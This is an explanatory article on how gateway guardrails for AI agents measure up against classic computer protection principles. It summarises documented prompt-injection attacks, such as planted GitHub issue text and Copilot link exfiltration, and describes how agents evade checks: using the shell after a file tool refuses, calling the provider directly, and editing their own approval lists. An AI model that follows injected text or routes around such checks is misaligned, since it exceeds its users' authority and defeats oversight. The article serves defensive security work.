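# Testing external guardrails for AI agents against classic computer protection principles

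## What is a gateway guardrail, and what principles is it tested against?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the model picks the steps, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, running a command or posting a message. Many organisations want a check on those steps that does not depend on the model's own judgement. A guardrail is any check meant to stop an agent from taking or completing a forbidden action. One common design puts the guardrail in a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its model provider, its tools or the network. The gateway can allow, refuse, change or record requests according to a policy, which is a set of rules defining the allowed actions and flows of information.

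Engineers faced the same underlying problem before AI agents existed, when computers began to serve many users at once and one user's program had to be kept away from another user's data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder drew eight design principles from that experience. The four that apply most directly to gateways are complete mediation, least privilege, fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism.

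### Why put the check outside the model?

A language model only produces output, usually text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. An ordinary program around the model then carries out the request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose user wants it to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. GitLab is a service where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a numbered entry for a bug or task, in which people other than the user can also write.

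If the agent reads the issue before it comments, everything written there enters the model's context alongside the user's task. The context is the text from which the model produces its next output. Some of the text in the issue may look like an instruction. Prompt injection is text in a web page, document or tool result that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give.

Developers cannot simply forbid a model to act on what it reads, because agents often need to do so. Tool documentation is useful because it changes what the agent does. Similarly, an agent asked to summarise issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such an adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far the change goes. But the model receives all the text as a single stream, with no reliable mark of origin.

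*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that defences inside the model, such as training, can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues that they cannot be the only boundary because persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways around them. Even if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, by letting it work but enforcing limits somewhere it cannot reach. This does not assume that the model is malicious. The limits should hold whether a forbidden request comes from an injected instruction, a mistake or a goal that nobody intended the model to have.

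### Three places for a gateway

Many organisations use models hosted by a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so every turn of the agent's loop sends a request to the provider and brings an output back. A gateway on this path receives everything that goes into the model (the task, the documents, the earlier tool results) and every tool call the model proposes. It can remove secrets from a prompt or hold back an output that contains a forbidden call. However, the program around the model carries out the call elsewhere, so the gateway receives the outcome only if a later prompt contains it.

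A gateway can also stand between the agent and its tools. The two usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An agent uses MCP to find out what tools a server offers and to call them. The protocol is now very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of its software kits, four times as many as earlier in the year.

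A tool gateway can read each tool's name, arguments and result, so it can still recognise an action such as "add a comment to issue 745". Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, each request sent over the web must repeat the operation and the tool's name in its headers, the labels in front of the message body, and servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Gateways can therefore sort traffic without opening the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can identify that the agent is trying to add a comment, but it has to read the arguments to find out which issue the comment is for.

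A tool gateway cannot observe what a tool does internally or what the agent does by a route that avoids the gateway. For example, a call that runs a command appears at the gateway as a line of text, though the command may start several other programs. The Model Context Protocol does not close these gaps. Its specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that application developers always let a human deny a call, but it does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

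The third position is the point where traffic leaves the machine, or leaves the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. Engineers call a gateway here an egress proxy. If the network offers no other way out, the proxy can monitor the connections of every program inside, including programs that don't use MCP. It gets less detail about each connection, though. It can record the destination, timing and volume, but it can read the content only where it can decrypt the traffic. It can't detect actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a local file.

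The best place to monitor an agent depends on how it works. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks at certain points on a screen would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its policy to the web messages the clicks produce, because those messages show which page and which action are involved. ceLLMate needs help from each website's developers to interpret the messages. Computer scientists call the general problem a semantic gap, meaning that the rule is written in terms of comments and issues, but the point where software can enforce it may handle only keystrokes or packets.

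An organisation can combine the positions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts egress proxies and tool gateways as parts of a single mechanism, provided they together check every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them.

### The path of one request

*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Tuskira product that covers both model traffic and tool traffic. To see how it handles a tool call, suppose the agent in the GitLab example reaches GitLab through an MCP server rather than a browser.

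1. The program around the model sends it the user's task and a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call with the name of the comment tool, the issue number 745 and the text of the comment. Nothing has happened on GitLab so far.
3. The program sends this call to the gateway, which its configuration lists as its tool server. With the call go a gateway key and the name of a profile, a set of permitted tools.
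4. The gateway checks the key, which belongs to a particular customer and role, and then checks whether the profile includes the comment tool.
5. If it does not, the gateway returns an error and writes the refusal to its log. GitLab receives nothing. The model gets the error as the result of its call and may try a different step.
6. If it does, the gateway fetches the real GitLab credential from an encrypted store, attaches it and forwards the request. The comment appears under issue 745, and the result travels back to the model.

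The gateway also shortens the list of tools that the agent sees, and it checks again when the agent calls a tool, so a call to an unlisted tool still fails. Not giving the agent credentials matters at least as much. Many teams copy passwords and access keys into each agent's configuration files, where anyone who obtains the file also obtains the keys. An agent without a GitLab credential gains little from bypassing the gateway to reach GitLab.

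The verdict is only as reliable as the information behind it. Pogorelec notes that, by default, a caller whose key has no profile attached can name its own profile, and so can choose among all the available permissions. To prevent this, operators have to bind each key to a profile themselves. The check in step 4 examines only the tool. To confine the agent to issue 745, a policy would also have to examine the arguments, and somebody would first have to work out which permissions the task needs.

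### Where the principles come from

Multics, designed from 1964 to 1967, was an early time-sharing system, one large computer for many simultaneous users. Its designers made protecting information a basic aim from the start. According to Smith (2012), Saltzer published an overview of the system's security mechanisms in 1974 with a list of five design principles, and the next year he and Schroeder expanded it into the tutorial that contains the eight. In an informal 1973 draft, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, Saltzer had already listed nine principles, including all four that bear on gateways here, and acknowledged that the designers put some of them into words only as the work went along. A footnote in the 1975 tutorial, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*, marks four of the eight principles, including fail-safe defaults and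 least privilege, as revisions of the 1974 material.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not present the principles as a theory. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and in every general-purpose system that testers had tried to break into, users could write programs that reached data they had no right to. The principles were what experience offered instead, a way to make flaws fewer and less serious:

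- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not depend on keeping the design secret.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the permissions the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise what users share, since shared machinery can carry information between them.
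- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes complete mediation as the main foundation of a protection system. The principle applies during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, since a check of authority is worthless if the requester can pose as someone else. It also means designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An approval that a user gives once, at the start of an agent's session, is one such remembered result.

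The first reason for least privilege is that a program with few permissions can do little harm when something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder write about accidents and errors, so this reason holds even without an attacker. Fewer permissions also mean fewer unintended interactions between powerful programs and, if a misuse is discovered, fewer programs to investigate.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system permits only what is on a list. If someone forgets an entry, a legitimate user is refused access and complains, and the operator soon corrects the list. If the system instead forbids only what is on a list, a forgotten entry lets through access that should have been blocked, and perhaps nobody ever notices in normal use. In a large system somebody will always fail to think about some object, so it is safer to deny access by default.

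The argument for economy of mechanism also starts from errors that go unnoticed in daily work. People doing their jobs do not try improper access paths, so they do not discover an error that opens one. Finding it takes techniques such as line-by-line inspection of the software, which is practical only if the mechanism is small.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says its principles are not absolute rules but "serve best as warnings". A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should then check whether something else takes care of the trouble or whether it is unimportant. A gateway that violates one of the four principles may therefore still be useful, depending on what the violation led to.

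Smith judged in 2012 that only two of the four principles, least privilege and fail-safe defaults, still thrived. Simplicity had lost out to the constant demand for new features, and complete mediation had become "sensible but obsolete". Modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and no single device has enough information to decide correctly. The three kinds of gateway fit this description rather well, since each has only partial information. The requirement that several checkpoints together cover every action answers Smith in principle, but it leaves open whether anyone can show that a given set of checkpoints does so.

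### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. A gateway corresponds to the guard, so it accomplishes nothing without the wall.

A stricter account of the guard already existed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, which meant that a legitimate user of the machine might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explained why existing systems could not cope: operating systems ran to more than 100,000 instructions, much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and a flaw in any of it could hand over the whole machine. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a running program to use data, other programs or devices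 with what the program's user may do, including whether the user may only read or also write. The mechanism that puts this into practice has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can vouch for a guard that others can alter.
- It must always be invoked, for all programs, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct.

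Anderson's second requirement is complete mediation, and the third is close to economy of mechanism. Tamper-proofing has no direct counterpart among the four principles, though an agent that can edit its gateway's configuration has in effect defeated all four. Least privilege and fail-safe defaults go beyond Anderson's requirements because they concern the content of the policy. A reference monitor could meet all three requirements and still provide no protection if its policy allowed everything.

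The monitor is part of a larger set of components that all have to work. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* in its glossary as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, both hardware and software, that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. In the GitLab example, this would include the gateway, its profiles, the credential store, and the underlying operating system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from the TCB and, in general, the tools as well. It treats the model as a potential attacker of the TCB, so any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use.

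If an organisation relies on training alone, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental weakness, because a rule the model has learned holds only with some probability, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a base. Moving enforcement into a gateway removes the model from the trusted computing base, unless the gateway uses another model as its judge.

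The summary volume of Anderson's study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), also warns that a system not designed for security from the beginning has "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". A gateway is often a retrofit to an existing agent, and how far the warning applies depends on what access the agent keeps. In Anderson's case, the operating system retained unrestricted access, so no addition could contain it. An agent that still has its own credentials and an open network connection is in a similar position, even with a gateway. If the gateway holds the only credential, the system's design has changed and the warning applies much less.

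### Who has applied the principles to agents?

In May 2025, Zhang, Su and colleagues argued in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should deliberately adopt the old principles. They chose four: least privilege, complete mediation, psychological acceptability and the later idea of defence in depth, which means using several layers that back each other up. Their design, AgentSandbox, separates a long-lived agent that knows the user's personal details from short-lived agents that each handle one task and then disappear. One component passes on only the data the task requires, and a firewall checks every message between a short-lived agent and the outside world. They complain that protocols such as MCP concentrate on authentication, transport and authorisation and do less about agents that blindly follow instructions. The July 2026 revision of MCP largely kept this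 focus, with six changes that tighten authorisation.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's agent is benign and that the attacker controls outside tools or agents. The later papers depend less on the agent behaving well. In December 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues named four obstacles to applying the principles to agents. Enforcement often depends on a probabilistic model. The right permissions change with each task. The border between a decision and an action is blurred, so it is hard to say where a check belongs. Finally, prompt injection exploits agents' openness to new instructions, which users also want.

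*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first released in May 2026 by several of the same researchers, builds on this analysis to argue that security must be enforced outside the model, at the boundary where its requests become actions. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and identifies the principles each one violated. All eleven involve an improper flow of information, six a breach of least privilege and three a breach of complete mediation. These cases show that the old categories can describe attacks on agents, but the researchers chose which attacks to include, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is in practice.

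Fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism are not among the categories in that analysis or the four principles that Zhang and colleagues chose. Both appear only in passing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that minimal, purpose-built components keep the trusted computing base small, and recommends rejecting any input that fails explicit criteria. AgentSandbox withholds personal data when releasing it seems to conflict with its policy, and may first have the agent ask the user for a justification.

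## Does every action of the agent pass through the gateway?

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected object. To apply this principle to a gateway, an organisation has to start with the effects it wants to control, such as a new comment on GitLab, and look for every way the agent could cause them. A gateway that correctly allows or blocks every request it receives still fails the principle if the agent can cause one of those effects without going through it.

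### The paths in the GitLab example

Suppose the agent from the GitLab example runs on a developer's laptop, and the organisation has placed a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway's comment tool is then one of several ways the agent can write to GitLab. The last row of the table covers a different effect, which is that the issue's text is disclosed to the model provider.

| Path | Does the tool gateway check it? | What the path requires |
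|---|---|---|
| The comment tool that the gateway offers | Yes: the tool on every call, and the issue number if the policy covers arguments | A gateway key |
| A shell or web tool built into the program around the model | No | A GitLab credential on the laptop and a network route to GitLab |
| A browser in which the developer is logged in to GitLab | No | Control of the browser |
| A second tool server, listed in the agent's configuration beside the gateway | No | An entry in the configuration and a GitLab credential |
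| The request that carries the issue's text to the model provider | No, though a gateway between the agent and the provider could | A provider key |

The gateway checks only the first path. How much the others matter depends on the credentials available to them, shown in the last column. A built-in shell may be able to contact GitLab, but GitLab will reject the comment if the laptop holds no credential. The browser is a bigger problem because the developer's login serves as the credential. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Instructions planted in a GitHub issue led the agent to a settings page on another site where the user was logged in, then made it copy personal details into the attacker's page.

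### Direct access to the model provider

A gateway between the agent and its model provider has the same weakness. A program with its own provider key can bypass the gateway and send requests straight to the provider. The gateway then cannot remove secrets from the prompt, block forbidden output or log the exchange.

The missing entries are hard to notice because, as Lyzr's *How to detect LLM calls that bypass your AI gateway* (2026) points out, a gateway's dashboard reports volume, cost and policy violations only for the traffic it received. Managers can easily mistake this partial record for a complete one, whereas an organisation without a gateway knows that it has no record. Lyzr sells software for managing agents and gives no data on how often direct calls occur, but the causes it lists are ordinary. Some services are older than the gateway, and provider tutorials teach developers to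 call the model directly. Developers also experiment with a personal key that ends up in production, or bypass the gateway during an outage and never switch back.

Lyzr has an interest in the problem, but a model provider confirms the central point. According to *Claude apps gateway deployment and operations*, Anthropic's guide for organisations that run its gateway for the coding agent Claude Code, the gateway does not force all model requests to pass through it. A developer with another credential can still call the provider directly unless network policy blocks that route.

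Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* advises organisations to connect automatic build and test jobs directly to the provider, bypassing the gateway, because signing in to the gateway requires a person at a browser. Nobody watches these jobs as they run, which makes the gap more serious than its place in the documentation suggests. An agent that runs unattended does use the gateway if a developer has already signed in on that machine.

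There are three main remedies, and each leaves something uncovered.

The first way to stop requests from bypassing the gateway is to control the credentials. Anthropic's gateway keeps the provider key inside the organisation's infrastructure and gives developers tokens that last an hour by default. Similarly, in the instructions for centrally managed laptops from another gateway, agentgateway, the laptop receives a key for the gateway, and the OpenAI and Anthropic keys stay off it. A program with only a gateway key cannot authenticate to the provider, wherever it runs. According to Microsoft's guidance for its Azure OpenAI service, without a gateway, client programs that cannot use the organisation's Microsoft identities have to share a single key with full access.

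An organisation can revoke only the keys issued under its own account, so a developer could still bypass the gateway with a privately bought key. Lyzr's claim that credential control makes bypass impossible everywhere is therefore too strong.

Limits on outgoing traffic also apply to traffic that uses private keys. Anthropic suggests blocking connections to its servers from everywhere except the gateway. For cloud systems, Microsoft's guidance describes making the model's network address private so that clients have to go through the gateway, which then needs careful protection itself. Lyzr notes that such limits don't apply to a laptop outside the company network, and that rules based on lists of IP addresses fail silently when a provider changes its addresses.

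Blocking Anthropic's server address can also disable a useful check. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends a request from the developer's machine to that address to ask whether the domain is safe. Anthropic tells operators who block the address to turn this check off.

The third remedy is to compare records. Lyzr recommends matching the provider's list of issued keys against the keys the gateway holds, and the provider's bill against the usage the gateway measured. An unmatched key or a lasting difference in the totals suggests that some calls went directly to the provider. The comparison depends on the provider keeping a separate record. According to Microsoft's guidance, the Azure OpenAI service collects its own usage data, though with some delay. The comparison takes little effort, but it finds a bypass only after the fact, and it misses usage on a private key, which is billed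 to a different account.

Administrators can also install settings that make Claude Code ignore an old key and require a gateway sign-in. These settings affect only Claude Code, so other software on the laptop can still use the key. The policy's limits on network destinations also depend on the client to apply them. On centrally managed machines that lack one opt-in setting, sessions started by the Claude Desktop application run without those limits, and Anthropic warns that nothing alerts the user. The gateway still refuses models that the policy does not allow, because it enforces that rule itself.

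### When the agent keeps its built-in tools

Many agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls, have built-in tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. An organisation that adds a gateway may leave these tools on. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports a test of this setup with two runtimes. Its tool gateway runs on a separate host, where the agent can neither read nor change the policy. When the built-in tools were left on, the model used them to carry out a sensitive action, and the gateway received no request to check.

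Kodathala reports the result in a single sentence, without naming the runtimes or giving the number of trials. The result shows that the failure happens in working systems, but gives little indication of how often. The bypass may not have been deliberate. If two of the listed tools can do the job, nothing in particular leads a model to choose the one with a check behind it. Both a well-behaved agent and one following an injected instruction could bypass a gateway this way.

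Kodathala concludes that the gateway cannot close this gap by itself and calls closing it a "deployment obligation", a duty of whoever installs the system. The paper offers three measures, in order of increasing strength:

1. A program scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports a failure if the gateway appears there alongside built-in tools that do the same things. Kodathala advises running it automatically with every software change, since a later edit can switch a tool back on.
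2. The operator places the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host's files.
3. The gateway keeps all the secrets. The agent refers to each one by name, and the gateway inserts the real value after it has approved the call.

In a trial with OpenClaw, an agent runtime, the scan passed a locked-down configuration and rejected one with overlapping tools. But the scan can only assess configurations it can read. Keeping the secrets on the gateway doesn't prevent actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file, so the second measure matters more for those actions.

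Kodathala sets the same condition in the main claim for aiAuthZ, which is that the gateway stops a deceived model from exceeding the user's authority "on every call routed through it".

### Whose authority is the gateway checking?

Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and gateways differ in what they identify. The token that Anthropic's gateway issues identifies the developer who approved the sign-in, but not the program using the token. Programs can label themselves, but those labels are unreliable because any program can set them. The gateway therefore can't reliably enforce a policy that permits something to "Claude Code" and denies it to other software.

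aiAuthZ ties authority to individual messages. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software signs every message with it. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a random number that is valid once, so an attacker cannot forge a message or send a captured one again. When the model proposes a tool call, the runtime has to attach the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the person who sent it. A web page may state that the owner has approved a payment, but the statement gives the agent no additional authority.

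This works when the attacker and the user have different identities at the gateway. If the user's agent reads a hostile page and follows its instructions, the resulting call arrives under the user's genuine identity. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and call rates apply in that case.

### Remembered approvals

Saltzer and Schroeder warn about remembering the result of an earlier check, and they add that the system must update remembered results if someone's authority changes.

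If an administrator disables a developer's account, for example, Anthropic's gateway may keep accepting that developer's token until the session ends, within an hour by default. For organisations whose identity systems cannot renew sessions silently, Anthropic suggests sessions of eight or twelve hours so that developers need not log in every hour. A disabled user can then keep access for that long. This delay may be tolerable when an employee leaves on good terms, but much less so after someone steals a laptop.

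A standing approval such as "always allow" can also fail when the user's authority stays the same but the requests change. A developer approves one call, with particular inputs, after looking at a particular screen. The stored rule may cover every later call to that tool, including one that the model proposes after reading a hostile web page. Complete mediation would require the system to check whether the new call falls within what the developer agreed to, which it cannot do using a rule that contains only the tool's name.

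Three of the attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses involve approvals of this sort:

- In the code editor Cursor, a malicious ticket from the task-tracking service Jira could make the agent leak access keys. The attack required that the developer had turned off approval for the Jira tools or had let the agent run without asking. The paper recommends restricting the agent to the folders it is working on.
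- Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly exempted one network command. An injected instruction could use the exempt command to send out secrets. The recommended repair is to check the destination as well as the command.
- Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, could edit the settings file that held its own list of pre-approved commands. An injected instruction could therefore add to the list. The researchers would make such files unchangeable for the agent and require a person to approve any edit.

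The last case adds a requirement to the 1975 condition. A remembered approval is useful only if the agent cannot write to the memory where it is stored.

Asking the user to approve every action is no solution either. Christodorescu and colleagues reject human confirmation of every page a browser agent visits, because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge. A more practical approach is to store fewer past decisions and discard them sooner. In aiAuthZ, a verified message supports tool calls only for a limited period, and the gateway checks the role and arguments again on each call. Claude Code stores a developer's approval of the settings that a gateway sends, but ties it to the gateway's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. If the certificate changes, the developer has to approve the settings again.

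Permissions that a system derives from a task raise the same problem. The task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" requires permission to write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs that permission but may still have it. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that clearing the agent's context and deriving the permissions again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. They leave open how to revise the permissions safely while untrusted text remains in the context.

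### Eleven attacks on real agents

The November 2026 version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still counts three of the eleven attacks in its table under complete mediation and six under least privilege. In an earlier version of the table, Christodorescu and colleagues also mark two attacks in which the agent could tamper with trusted components and two in which the weak link was a human, or an agent deceived like one. An attack can count under several principles.

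The researchers call the cases representative but describe no procedure for selecting or scoring them. Ten of the eleven come from blog posts by co-author Johann Rehberger, and Marina Simakov published the other, the Cursor attack. The scores are also inconsistent within the paper. Its text attributes the Cursor attack to incomplete mediation as well, which would raise that count from three to four, and adds a breach of least privilege to an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, which would raise that count from six to seven. Because the scoring is so loose, the difference between three and six means little.

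One of the three cases marked for complete mediation involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker sent the user a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for other private data and placed it, in a disguised form, inside a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Nothing had checked whether the user had authorised the extra searches. The researchers recommend filtering links and asking for approval before the assistant opens sensitive data, though they regard both as incomplete because nobody can list every safe web address.

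In the second case, a text file uploaded to DeepSeek's chat service contained an encoded program. The model decoded the program, which then ran in the user's browser and stole the token that kept the user logged in, so the attacker could take over the account. The encoding got the program past the input filter, and no later check stopped it once it was decoded. The recommended defence is to strictly separate uploaded data from anything a browser will execute.

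The third, which Rehberger named Terminal DiLLMa, affected command-line tools that use a language model. A terminal displays most text but treats certain sequences of characters as instructions. An injected prompt could make the model produce such sequences, causing the terminal to change the clipboard or leak data. Nothing checked the model's output before it reached the terminal, and the researchers propose adding a filter there.

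In the DeepSeek and Terminal DiLLMa cases, the harm came from displaying the model's output. This required no tool call, so a gateway between the agent and its tools might have received nothing to check. In the Copilot case, such a gateway could have checked the searches, but the data left through a link on the user's screen. An inventory of paths like the one for GitLab therefore has to include the screen. A gateway between the model and the runtime receives this output and could filter it if it detected the danger.

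These cases also stretch the term, because the 1975 principle concerns checks of authority, while two of the three attacks result from poor filtering of input or output. The November 2026 version adds a better example in its argument, though not in the table. In that incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents got around a block on direct connections because a permitted service made requests for them.

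### Checks that miss the meaning of an action

Even if every path has a checkpoint, the semantic gap may leave the checkpoint without enough information to decide. The same click could post a comment or delete the issue, depending on the page, so a rule about clicks would have to block both or allow both. Raw commands pose a similar problem. Complete mediation therefore depends on where checks are placed as well as how often they run. A check on a file tool is of little use if the agent can read the same file through the shell.

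Conventional computers reduce the gap by checking at several layers. An operating system can control which folders a browser writes to, but it cannot distinguish cookies, the small records websites use to recognise a user, from other data. The browser can, so it controls which site receives which cookie. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents lack such intermediate layers, because the model turns a broad instruction directly into a low-level action.

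One response is to check actions at an existing layer where their meaning is still visible. The browser sandbox ceLLMate does this by checking web requests instead of clicks. This also improves coverage, since there are many ways to operate a page but far fewer kinds of request. However, the method cannot cover actions that stay on the user's machine. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how to turn a task in ordinary language into the right rules for requests.

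Another approach is to create a layer where the agent's actions can be checked. In the research systems CaMeL and FIDES, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe them, the agent first writes a program that would complete the task. Other software can then examine where the program would send data and compare the program with the user's goal. This works only if the tools have clear meanings. The software can infer a good deal from "add a comment to issue 745", but perhaps very little from "run this command".

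Some rules are hard to enforce at any layer. What counts as sensitive in "Do not share sensitive data" depends on the recipient and the purpose, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policy languages cannot express such judgements. A policy can also permit each call in a series even though the user would have refused the combined result, as Kodathala points out.

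## Are programs and other agents that the agent starts also checked?

A gateway can judge little from the text of a command, because the text describes only how the work begins. When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts a process, a running program with its own memory, open files and network connections. The process normally runs under the account of the person who launched the agent, so it can read and change whatever that person can. It can also start other processes, called child processes, with the same rights.

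A tool gateway checks a command before it runs. The resulting process then gets its files and connections from the operating system, and nothing it does has to pass through the gateway. Suppose the agent in the GitLab example runs the project's tests before commenting that issue 745 is done. The command may be only two words long, but the test program it starts loads code from the project, possibly including code the agent wrote earlier. That code can open files, contact servers and start helper programs, while the gateway logs only the approved test command.

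Agents can start other things that raise the same problem:

- A background job is a process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned. The gateway approved the start and may receive nothing afterwards.
- A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Its calls reach the gateway if it uses the gateway's tools, but if it shares its parent's key, the gateway cannot tell which of them made a request.
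- A tool server on the same machine is also a process, often with the user's full access, and its internal steps stay hidden from the gateway.

### How agents compare with operating systems

Operating systems have for decades had to control programs that start other programs, so they offer a standard to compare agents against. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents, using product documentation, source code and research papers. Because they started from textbooks rather than from known attacks, they could also record protections that agents lack.

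| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Carried over with essentially the same behaviour | 11 | Reading and writing files |
| Degraded | Present, but the protection fails if the model ignores an instruction or the agent takes a route without the check | 26 | Keeping file access inside the project folder |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
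| Mutated | Present, but with different behaviour | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state |

Of the 11 intact mechanisms, seven are functions and four are protections, such as sandboxing. All four protections act at the boundary between the agent and its host computer.

The figure of 65 counts a missing crash report the same as missing privilege levels, so it does not measure danger. In addition, 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. "Ring 0" in the title is a metaphor. It is the processor's most privileged level, reserved for the core of the operating system, but an agent usually has only its user's rights. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no less privileged level inside it for untrusted text, so a user's request and a stranger's web page can both lead to actions with the same authority.

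### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Documentation is often not enough to tell whether software enforces a limit or only instructs the model to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container, a kind of sandbox, with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the software would block an action whatever a model would choose. In others, a real model decided what to do, usually five times per test.

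Sixteen of the 25 mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted, and seven gained a more precise description. The other two changed from missing to degraded because all three products had some identifier for a running task and some label for the sender of a message.

The study tests whether a boundary holds and gives no success rates for attacks. Five identical results in five runs are weak evidence that the result is always the same, because the 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 57%. All three products ran with the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, so the real-model runs don't show how Claude Code behaves with Claude. The scripted runs avoid this problem, but their results also apply only to the versions tested. The researchers tested Claude Code 2.1.289, and Anthropic's documentation already describes features that require 2.1.296.

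### Checks that belong to a single tool

One experiment had the agent write a harmless file outside its workspace, the folder it was supposed to work in. In bypass mode, which turns off most approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked the write, but the file tools of the other two products allowed it. A shell command could write the file in all three products. When a real model ran in Gemini CLI, it used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it.

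The result is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that access checks sit in individual tools and not in the process. In the default mode and the mode that accepts file edits, the tests did not get past Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox, which limits the process, or Claude Code's approval prompt. The bypass results still matter for unattended agents, since people often turn off prompts when nobody is there to answer them.

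Network access was similar. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host in all three products.

For an outside overseer, a refusal from one tool is evidence only about that tool. A gateway may refuse a file write and then approve a command that creates the same file, with nothing in its log to connect the two. Anyone testing a guardrail therefore has to check whether the file exists. For this reason, Li and colleagues judged results by the state of the container, after one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the software had refused.

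The models' careful behaviour can also hide a missing check. In another experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected a write based on the old version. Yet the real model preserved the other edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again or adding to the end. An organisation that observed only such runs could easily conclude that the software enforced the rule.

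### What sub-agents inherit

Li and colleagues asked a parent agent and its sub-agent to make the same forbidden write in every permission mode of the three products. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

A limit on the parent therefore also bound the sub-agent in every run. But dividing a task among sub-agents did not reduce any agent's authority. A sub-agent that only has to read web pages for its parent may also be able to change the parent's files, so an instruction injected into one of those pages could lead it to change them.

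According to the vendors' documentation, sub-agents are meant to inherit permission settings from the main session, so one click can loosen the limits on several agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent can have its own permission mode, but Anthropic says Claude Code ignores a stricter mode if the main conversation runs in bypass mode or accepts edits automatically. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a user can define a Codex sub-agent as read-only, but Codex also passes on permission choices the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file has different defaults.

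Giving a sub-agent fewer tools is not a reliable substitute for checking what it does. Anthropic notes, for example, that a sub-agent without editing tools can still change files through the shell if it keeps that tool.

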